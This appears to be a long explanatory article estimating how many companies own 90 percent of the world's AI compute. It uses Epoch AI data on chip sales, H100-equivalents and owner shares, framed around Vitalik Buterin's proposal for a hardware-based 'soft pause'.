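# How Few Companies Control 90 Percent of the World's AI Compute

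## What does it mean for a few companies to control 90 percent of AI compute?

AI compute is the processing power of the specialised data-centre chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, together owned about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips and data centres. That is the latest date its ownership figures cover. Reaching 90 percent takes at least a dozen companies in all, and probably several times as many as the original five. Much smaller owners hold most of the additional 19 percentage points, and no public dataset lists them all.

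### Where the 90 percent comes from

The 90 percent figure comes from an emergency proposal in *d/acc* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. "d/acc" is his shorthand for speeding up technologies that protect people (vaccines, air filtering, secure software) without giving more power to a central authority. The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him this programme might be enough if there were fifty years to carry it out, but human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous part down. Buterin then works out what regulation he would support if they were right.

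His first answer is to make people legally liable for harm done by the AI systems they use, deploy or develop. His second is the soft pause, which he would support only if something more "muscular" proved necessary. The aim is to set up, in advance, the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year or two would matter a lot, because a year of work on a wartime footing can match a hundred years of complacent work.

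Buterin mentions simpler ways to do this, such as making owners register their hardware and verifying its location, but he spends the most time on a cryptographic version. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provided new signatures every week. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. He wants this because a legal order to shut down invites exemptions, especially for armed forces, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

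Because the target is 90 to 99 percent of compute rather than all of it, the scheme can be limited to industrial-scale hardware. Nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. He also expects that a weekly check-in would annoy ordinary users enough to create pressure against ever extending the scheme to them. He thinks regulation based on compute would hold up better than regulation based on money. A Californian bill, SB-1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. The amount of compute, by contrast, has mattered across several generations of AI, so cutting it tenfold to a hundredfold could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway system.

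Buterin concedes that all this is a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. A second limitation, which matters more for counting companies, is that his trusted chip would go into newly made hardware, and the millions of AI chips already in data centres don't have one. Anyone who wanted to cut compute by 90 percent with existing hardware would have to go through the companies that own it, and Buterin doesn't say how many companies that would be.

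He still favours slowing down, though his recent remarks concern growth rather than an emergency cut. In November 2026 he wrote that a slowdown in building ever larger data centres "seems quite net good", as Frances reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026). Other people have since proposed pauses that also work through hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested halting the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips that run existing models. Two of them explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Their plan relies on near-monopolies in the chip supply chain, a narrower bottleneck than ownership of compute.

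### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

A few chip families account for nearly all the compute in the public estimates. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) supply most of it and go to the widest range of buyers. AMD sells competing GPUs, most of which went to Meta and Microsoft in 2024, according to estimates. Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon has its Trainium chips, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend line.

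A chip's family is often enough to identify its owner. Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, and it assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, since it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Google may not remain the only owner of TPUs, because the chip company Broadcom plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because almost anyone could be the buyer.

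Counting chips one by one would mislead, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which are precise enough for much of what AI models do. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses their 16-bit figures instead.

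The unit is based on rated specifications, but chips rarely run at their rated peak, and how useful a chip is depends on the job. This matters most when comparing different chip families. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), for instance, describes Huawei overtaking Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by rated performance, but warns that this may not hold for real performance. Overrating one company's chips distorts every owner's share. If a company has 25 percent of the world's rated compute, but its chips do a fifth less work than their rating while everyone else's match theirs, its true share is 20 out of 95, or about 21 percent, and every other owner's share is slightly larger than it appeared.

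According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The lower figure assumes that hardware takes one quarter to install after delivery. A 90 percent cut would have left the world with 1.6 to 2 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using alone at the time.

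### Owning, using and hosting

"Control" of a chip can mean at least three things, and different companies may do each of them.

Most of the published figures are based on who owns the compute. For example, xAI, the AI developer that merged into SpaceX in 2026, owns a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1, which has a capacity of around 300,000 H100e. It agreed that year to rent all of that capacity to Anthropic, but the chips still count as xAI's.

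OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that uses AI compute it doesn't own. At the end of 2025, it ran its research, training and products on about 1.74 million H100e, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It owned very little of that hardware and instead rented from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Hosting means providing the building and the power. Oracle spends the vast majority of its capital budget on computing equipment because it leases its data centres from other firms. So when OpenAI trains a model on Oracle's machines, it uses chips that Oracle owns, in a building that may well belong to a third company.

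Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, without a strict legal or financial test, and advises against using its figures to value anyone's assets. It may assign a data centre's compute to a technology company even when outside investors or the site's developer hold part of the data centre through a joint venture, as they do with some of xAI's facilities. When one company rents compute from another, Epoch AI counts it as belonging to the cloud company that supplies it. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, the newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. By the usual rule those chips belong to the neocloud, even though Microsoft rents them out again to its own customers.

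Counting the companies that use the compute instead gives a much lower share. Epoch AI's estimates of use cover five developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. Their median figures add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running at the end of 2025. The true share could be much higher or lower, since the range for DeepMind alone is 1 million to 2.5 million. But Epoch AI also concluded in a separate analysis that the five together probably had less than half. The rest of the world's AI compute is used for tasks such as choosing advertisements and videos, running smaller companies' models, and generating images. If the leading AI laboratories all stopped work and everyone else carried on, the world's use of AI compute would fall by far less than 90 percent.

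For the soft pause, counting compute by owner is better than counting it by user. An owner can switch off a machine no matter who is renting it, while a user who stops renting only frees it for the next customer. Ownership is still an imperfect measure of control, because customers have contracts, joint owners have rights, and a data center's landlord can cut the power. But it assigns each chip to one company, so the shares add up to 100 percent without double counting.

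### The concentration curve and N90

Suppose every owner's share is known. Put the owners in order from the largest down and call their shares $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge s_3 \ge \dots$, in percent of world compute. The cumulative concentration curve is the running total:

$$C(k) = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

N90 is the smallest number of companies that together own at least 90 percent of the compute (the smallest $k$ for which $C(k) \geq 90$). N50, N75 and N99 are the same measure for 50, 75 and 99 percent.

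The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, since each new company adds less than the one before. On the steep part, an error of a few points hardly changes the count. On the flat part it can change the count a lot. Here is a made-up market of six firms, before and after a modest shift in shares (all figures in percent):

| Firm | Share before | Running total | Share after | Running total |
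|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 27 | 67 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 15 | 82 |
| D | 4 | 94 | 6 | 88 |
| E | 3 | 97 | 6 | 94 |
| F | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 |

Before the shift, A and B together hold more than half the market, so N50 is 2. Adding C brings the total to exactly 90 percent, so N90 is 3. Then B loses three points and C loses five, and the three small firms pick them up. N90 rises from 3 to 5, although only eight percent of the market changed hands and the order of the firms stayed the same. N50, N75 and N99 stay at 2, 3 and 6, so someone who looked only at those would have missed the change.

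An example with six firms understates the problem, because N90 can never exceed six. Suppose that E and F in the second market are actually sixty small cloud companies with 0.2 percent each, which a statistician had grouped together. Firms A to D still hold 88 percent, so reaching 90 percent now takes ten of the small companies as well, and N90 rises from 5 to 14. N50 remains 2 no matter how finely we divide the bottom of the market.

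If the companies counted so far fall $g$ percentage points short of the target and no remaining company owns more than $s$ percent, reaching the target takes at least $g/s$ more companies. A missing point adds at most one company to the count if the next-largest owner has 5 percent, but at least five if each remaining company has 0.2 percent or less. N90 therefore depends on the shares of the smaller companies, which outsiders know least about.

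The real data also group many owners together, as in the example. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other", which includes dozens of neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States but mostly owned by companies. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who holds how much.

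## How can anyone estimate who owns the world's AI chips?

Companies rarely reveal how many AI chips they buy, and chip makers seldom publish how many they sell. But chip makers do report their revenue to investors. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), the dataset behind the 71 percent figure, divides that revenue by average prices to estimate the number of chips sold. It then allocates the chips to owners using remarks on earnings calls, estimates by market analysts, capital budgets and the electrical capacity of data centres. It lists any chips it can't assign to a named owner under "Other".

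The evidence is better for the first step than for the second, because a few companies have disclosed actual totals but hardly anyone has published one for an individual buyer.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia has long reported what its data-centre business earns from computing hardware, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates how much of that money came from each model of chip, mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then calculates:

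$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{computing revenue} \times \text{the model's share of it}}{\text{average price per chip}}$$

In the year to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $102 billion from computing hardware and related services. Roughly 80 percent came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and the closely related H200). At an average price of $28,200, that revenue represents about 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's more careful quarter-by-quarter estimate is about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

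The price is the weakest input. Press and analyst reports put an H100 anywhere between $20,000 and $40,000, depending on the date and on whether the figure covered a bare chip or a share of a complete server. For 2024, Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000. A billion dollars buys 40,000 chips at $25,000 each and about 31,000 at $32,000, so even this narrower range leaves the count uncertain by more than a quarter.

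Sales figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed in late 2025 provide a check on the revenue model. He said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwells, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. The totals are close, at 7 million chips from Huang and 6.8 million from the model, but a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so Huang's figures imply roughly 8 percent more computing power than the model does. Some of the Blackwells missing from the model's count may be a cheaper, weaker variant, which would shrink the gap.

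Google's TPUs had no market price through 2025, because Google kept them all and rented them out. The available evidence comes from Broadcom, which does the physical design and arranges manufacturing. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. About 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. To get a price per chip, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin of around 60 percent:

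$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{cost}}{1 - \text{margin}} = \frac{\$1{,}000}{1 - 0.6} = \$2{,}500$$

This method implies that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7, which costs around $5,000 to make. Two other published estimates are close to that, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same spending. The discrepancy matters less because the TPUv7 was only a small part of production in 2025, and the firm's prices for older models match Epoch AI's.

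Indirect estimates can be badly wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two data-centre campuses Amazon built for Anthropic. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure.

### Dividing Nvidia's chips among the buyers

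Nvidia doesn't name its biggest customers in these figures, but it often tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue they bring in as a group. Epoch AI collected five of these statements:

| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Nvidia's name for the group |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | cloud service providers |
| January 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers |
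| April 2025 | just under 50% | large cloud service providers |
| July 2025 | about 50% | large cloud service providers |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | hyperscalers |

The last row describes a different group from the row before it. "Large cloud service providers" presumably means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. "Hyperscalers" does include Meta, and Nvidia's finance chief confirmed on the January 2026 call that the figure covered the top five customers. If four companies brought in 50 percent in mid-2025, all five brought in about 60 percent, and their share had fallen to the low fifties by January 2026.

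Nvidia also sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell, which resell them. Epoch AI assumes that the statements count these chips as sales to the final buyer. This seems right, since so much hardware goes through middlemen that the hyperscalers could hardly account for half of Nvidia's direct sales.

Epoch AI divides the group's share among its members using two sets of analyst estimates. Bloomberg analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated in late 2024 how many Nvidia AI chips each company had bought that year.

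| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no figure | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's figures are chip counts, so Epoch AI scaled them to make the five companies' combined share 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft bought 485,000 of the five companies' 1,199,000 chips, or about 40 percent, which works out to 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The 45 percent is Bloomberg's total with some added for Oracle, so Omdia's count can confirm the five companies' relative shares but not their combined share.

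Epoch AI then averaged and rounded the two sets and converted them into shares of data-centre revenue. The data-centre business made up about 88 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2024, and the hyperscalers presumably buy little else from the company, so Meta's average of 9.5 percent of all revenue becomes 9.5 / 0.88, or about 11 percent of data-centre revenue.

Epoch AI had no new analyst figures for 2025, so it looked at capital spending. Microsoft and Meta are the most useful cases because they rely mainly on Nvidia, whereas Google and Amazon also spend heavily on their own chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $194 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of that revenue, it would have spent about $21 billion with Nvidia, or 30 percent of its $72 billion capital budget for 2025. That share of the budget would be no higher than in 2024, which would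 be strange when AI was driving the budget's growth. If Meta accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, the share of its budget going to Nvidia would rise to 35 percent. Epoch AI found this more plausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue.

The evidence for that change is thin. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia spending directly from capital budgets, it got 11 percent for Meta again, and 18 percent for Microsoft instead of 21. On the other hand, Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been about 12.5 percent of all those sold. Meta never confirmed that it bought that many.

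Amazon's and Google's shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose for a different reason. In 2024 they and Microsoft together made up about 37 percent of that revenue, and Oracle's share was still small. By 2025 the four companies had reached 50 percent, so at least one of them must have increased its share. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to Oracle and part to Amazon and Google. A collapse in Amazon's and Google's purchases is unlikely, because The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell systems. An order of $10 billion is about 5 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Some of those orders were later delayed or cancelled, but the companies presumably bought other Nvidia chips too.

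The estimate for Oracle is the least certain of the five. Oracle's capital budget was about half of Meta's, which would suggest a 6 percent share of Nvidia's sales. But nearly all of Oracle's budget goes to equipment, so Epoch AI settled on 7 to 8 percent. That implies Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Its largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e by September. It seems reasonable that about half of Oracle's new chips went to its largest project, since it also had other customers.

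### Correcting for the discount

Revenue shares don't exactly match chip shares because buyers pay different prices. According to SemiAnalysis, another industry research firm, hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Microsoft therefore gets more chips per dollar than a small cloud company does.

Let $p$ be the full price, $d$ the hyperscalers' discount and $h$ their share of the market. The average price across all buyers is:

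$$\bar p = h\,p(1-d) + (1-h)\,p = p(1-hd)$$

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the company really paid only $p(1-d)$. The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

$$\frac{\bar p}{p(1-d)} = \frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With $h = 0.5$, the factor is $0.975/0.95 \approx 1.03$ for a 5 percent discount and $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$ for a 10 percent discount. Epoch AI multiplies the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor. A hyperscaler that supplies 20 percent of the revenue therefore gets between 20.5 and 21.1 percent of the chips. Buyers who pay full price get 2.5 to 5 percent fewer chips than their share of revenue would suggest.

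Here $h$ should be the share of chips, but the 50 percent is based on revenue. Correcting this would change the factor by at most 0.3 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether small buyers pay that much more. Nvidia invests in neoclouds to avoid depending on a few giant customers, and this may narrow the price gap.

The correction applies only to Nvidia's main products. Nvidia also made weakened chips for China that complied with American export rules. Epoch AI leaves these out of the American companies' shares because those companies had no reason to buy them.

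### Working out CoreWeave's chips from its electricity

CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud, and it reports more about its hardware than the hyperscalers do. Before its stock market listing in March 2025, it disclosed that it had ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity, and 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in a year:

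$$\frac{290{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{197{,}000 \text{ GPUs}} \approx 1{,}472 \text{ watts per GPU}$$

This figure includes power for the rest of the server and the equipment around it, since an H100 alone draws at most 700 watts. It is close to the roughly 1,454 watts that Epoch AI estimates an installed H100 should need, based on server specifications, so nearly all the new chips were probably H100s or H200s.

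During 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts but kept reporting power capacity, which was 420, 470, 590 and 850 MW at the end of the four quarters, a gain of 490 MW over the full year. The number of chips this represents depends on the mix of models, because Blackwells use more power than earlier chips. The two main Blackwell models need about 2,080 and 2,258 watts per chip once installed. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix that Nvidia was selling outside China and installed the chips after a delay. It shortens this delay from a full quarter early in the year to about five weeks by the end, because CoreWeave was growing so fast that storing chips for three months would have tied up billions of dollars.

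The result is about 247,000 new GPUs, averaging just under 2,000 watts each. Including the older ones, CoreWeave had roughly 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e. The older chips count for about one H100e each and the new ones for a little over two.

CoreWeave must also have had chips waiting for the buildings it would open in early 2026. Including them brings the total to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. Epoch AI's write-up puts the waiting stock at 79,000 GPUs, but its own totals imply about 23,000, equivalent to about 71,000 H100e.

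One of two cross-checks uses CoreWeave's revenue. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a Blackwell rents for $3, and customers use 80 percent of the available hours, CoreWeave's fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. But the 249,000 older GPUs, running all year at those rates, would account for $3.5 billion of that estimate, and over half of the new capacity arrived in the last quarter, too late to earn much. The check therefore mostly confirms the number of older chips, which provide only about a third of the fleet's computing power.

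The other check uses electricity. The Abilene campus has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At the same density, CoreWeave's 850 MW would hold 734,000 H100e, 6 percent less than the main estimate for its running chips. This is a better test of the newer hardware, although both figures depend on similar assumptions about how much power a server needs.

### The remaining owners

xAI also gets an estimate based on its data centres. Epoch AI adds up the capacity of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two large sites near Memphis, which comes to about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This probably understates what the company owned, because it leaves out most chips that had arrived but weren't running yet, as well as a site in Atlanta with a reported 12,000 GPUs. For the hyperscalers, by contrast, Epoch AI counts chips when the maker books the sale.

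TPUs and Trainium chips don't have to be divided among owners, because Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon owned all the Trainium chips, at least through 2025. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips in late 2025 and early 2026, but Broadcom's executives mentioned no deliveries in December 2025, and Epoch AI concludes that few or none had arrived by then.

AMD's sales are harder to divide among its customers. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the main AI chips AMD sold in 2024, Microsoft 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI considers it unusual for two buyers to take 80 percent of a product, so it treats the shares of Meta and Microsoft as upper estimates and applies them to 2025 with wide ranges, such as 30 to 60 percent for Meta. An error in these shares matters much less than the same error would for Nvidia, because AMD earned only about $5 billion from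 AI chips in 2024, a twentieth of Nvidia's computing revenue.

The single Chinese category also includes the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately and leaves them out of its main totals.

### Random draws and missing chips

Each of these estimates combines several uncertain numbers. To measure the combined uncertainty, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model, a program that repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. One run might use a price of $27,000 for an H100 and give Meta 42 percent of AMD's chips, while the next might use $31,000 and 55 percent. The CoreWeave estimate uses 10,000 runs. The published estimate is the middle result, and the published range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million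 H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

These ranges are easy to misread when comparing two companies. If Nvidia sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and company A bought exactly 20 percent of them and company B exactly 18 percent, A would own 2.0 to 2.8 million and B would own 1.8 to 2.5 million. The ranges overlap, but A owns more in every run. Epoch AI warns readers about this because much of the uncertainty about Nvidia's output affects all its customers together.

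Random draws also can't reveal a mistake that every run shares. If "large cloud service providers" included a fifth company, the model would still assign that company's chips to the other four, and the range around the answer wouldn't widen.

Epoch AI's dataset omits the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's AI chips, and those of smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Epoch AI thinks that all the omitted chips together are likely to make up under 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It bases this on limited research into each company, on the supply of specialised memory and packaging, and on its sense that it would have heard of a maker as large as AMD.

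It also left out Amazon's Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025, for lack of evidence about how many chips there were. The totals also exclude Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered hardware, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. But they may overstate the number of chips still in use, because the sales data goes back to 2022 and doesn't subtract any that have since failed or been retired.

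The biggest gap is between chips sold and chips running. The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 is based on a one-quarter delay between sale and operation. With a two-quarter delay, Epoch AI estimates that only about 12 million were running. Even if the delay were the same for every owner, it would change their shares of running compute, because it would exclude more of the compute belonging to the owners that had grown fastest.

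### Checking the estimates from outside

Several figures share Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent checks on its estimates. Epoch AI uses Omdia's and Bloomberg's estimates as inputs. It also calculates how much memory and packaging the world's AI chips require, but it takes the number of chips from its own sales data. Its estimates of the compute that AI developers use are more independent because they rely on the power capacity that some developers disclose, although Epoch AI fills the gaps with analyst estimates and its own analysis.

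AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that tries to predict AI development over the coming years, estimates the world total. Its figures for total available compute rise from 4 million H100e to 8.5, 18, 40 and then 100 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million is consistent with that series, but the forecast partly relies on Epoch AI's measurements of how fast chips improve. A world total also can't show who owns the chips.

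The best check on the hyperscalers' combined share comes from Nvidia's newer accounts. Nvidia used to report its data-centre sales to customers as one segment, as Our World in Data (2026) explains, and in the quarter ending April 2026 it began to divide them in two. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, according to Jon Peddie Research. The other part covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Nvidia applied the new categories to earlier quarters as well, and then revised them three months later. The sums below compare both versions with Epoch AI's estimates for the five hyperscalers:

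| Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Hyperscale category, first version | 47% | 55% |
| Nvidia's Hyperscale category, revised | 52% | 64% |
| Epoch AI's five hyperscalers | about 53% | 55–60% |

Nvidia first put $33.8 billion of its data-centre revenue for the January 2026 quarter, or 54 percent, under Hyperscale. That fits its earlier statement that its top five customers made up slightly over half. It later revised the Hyperscale figure to $42.2 billion, or 68 percent. The 68 percent figure is consistent with the earlier statement only if the revised category includes sizeable customers outside the top five, which its definition allows. The first version is therefore probably the better guide to the five companies, and it suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of their share is about right for 2025 or slightly too high.

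Nothing comparable exists for single companies, and the analysts' older counts don't inspire much confidence. Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought 150,000 of the 500,000 H100s sold in one quarter of 2023, or 30 percent each, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* (2023). For 2024, Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought more than twice as many chips as Meta. Buying may really have changed that much in a year, but Epoch AI applies the analysts' later shares to 2023, when Meta's true share may have been far above 11 percent.

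Mistakes in the 2023 estimates don't matter much now, because chips sold that year are a small part of the total. More than half of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold during 2025, the year for which Epoch AI had no analyst estimates of individual Nvidia customers.

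## How much do the largest American companies own?

Seven American companies owned about 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 5 million.

| Rank | Company | Holding (million H100e) | Share of world total | Running total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% | its own TPUs, some Nvidia |
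| 2 | Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 42% | Nvidia, a little AMD |
| 3 | Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 54.5% | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| 4 | Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 66% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| 5 | Oracle | 1.1 | 5.5% | 71.5% | Nvidia, a little AMD |
| 6 | CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 75.8% | Nvidia |
| 7 | xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 78.5% | Nvidia |

Epoch AI gives its estimates for Google, Meta, CoreWeave and xAI in writing. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) describes an Epoch AI chart that shows just under 3.5 million H100e for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon and just over 1 million for Oracle. These chart readings are a little rough, but their total can't be far wrong, because the five hyperscalers' holdings add up to 71.5 percent of the world's compute and Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 percent.

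Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because that quarter's data weren't final. The holdings have probably grown a great deal since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of all the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

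### Three companies own half, and six own three quarters

Google and Microsoft together own 42 percent, and Amazon brings the total to 54.5 percent, so N50 is 3. It would take a large error in the estimates to change this number. If Google's TPUs amounted to only 3.1 million H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the top three companies would still own about 10 million out of 19.1 million, or 52 percent. If Meta owned slightly more than Amazon, N50 would still be 3.

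N75 is 6 by a narrow margin. Adding CoreWeave's 4.3 percent to Epoch AI's figure of 71 percent for the five hyperscalers gives 75.3 percent, or about 15.05 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million. If the total were 20.1 million, those six companies would own less than three quarters of it and N75 would be 7, and nobody knows the total precisely enough to rule that out.

An error that Epoch AI has since fixed shows how easily N75 can change. Epoch AI had credited Oracle with its Nvidia chips without properly subtracting them from "Other", so it counted about 1 million H100e twice. The correction, dated 15 April 2026 in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), lowered the world total by about 5 percent. Of the old total of about 21 million H100e, the five hyperscalers owned 68 percent. This probably explains why Epoch AI at first described their share as about two-thirds, and why Network World,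 writing five days before the correction, gave it as more than 60 percent. All seven companies together would have owned just under 75 percent, so N75 would have been at least 8, while N50 would still have been 3.

### Google and its TPUs

Google leads because it has so many of its own chips, TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. Nvidia chips provide most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* points out that every other hyperscaler relies mainly on Nvidia.

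Having its own chips also saves Google money. It spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which implies that it spent around $17 billion with Nvidia over roughly the same period. So Google probably paid Nvidia more than it paid for TPUs, even though Nvidia chips make up only about a quarter of its fleet. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from TPUs, since the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment and the TPU figure covers only chips.

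Google keeps buying from Nvidia partly because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres, according to one industry analyst. By August 2024 it had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, they would equal 1 million H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of all Google's Nvidia compute. Google had also bought older Nvidia chips, so either part of the order arrived late or never arrived, or Google owns more Nvidia hardware than Epoch AI estimates.

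Google would probably stay in first place even if Epoch AI has overestimated its TPUs. With 3.1 million H100e of TPUs and a little over 1 million H100e of Nvidia chips, it would have more than 4 million, compared with Microsoft's 3.4 million. Installation delays don't change Google's share much either. If chips take three months to install, about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, which is again a quarter of the world's running total.

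The choice of unit could matter more. Epoch AI also has an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when AI agents work through long texts, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw computing speed. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip counts as eight of the older H200s, a much bigger gap than in peak 8-bit operations. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak computing power but about 73 percent of its capacity for this kind of work, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Most of Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 were older models, so its share by this index would probably have been below 25 percent.

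### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft comes second because it buys more from Nvidia than anyone else. Its 21 percent share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue implies that it spent roughly $40 billion with Nvidia in the year to January 2026, and its capital budget for 2025 was about $110 billion. The Information's sources at Nvidia also named Microsoft as the company's biggest customer in 2024. Microsoft also has some AMD chips and some AI processors of its own design. Epoch AI leaves the Microsoft-designed processors out of its count, but there are far fewer of them than of Google's TPUs or Amazon's in-house chips.

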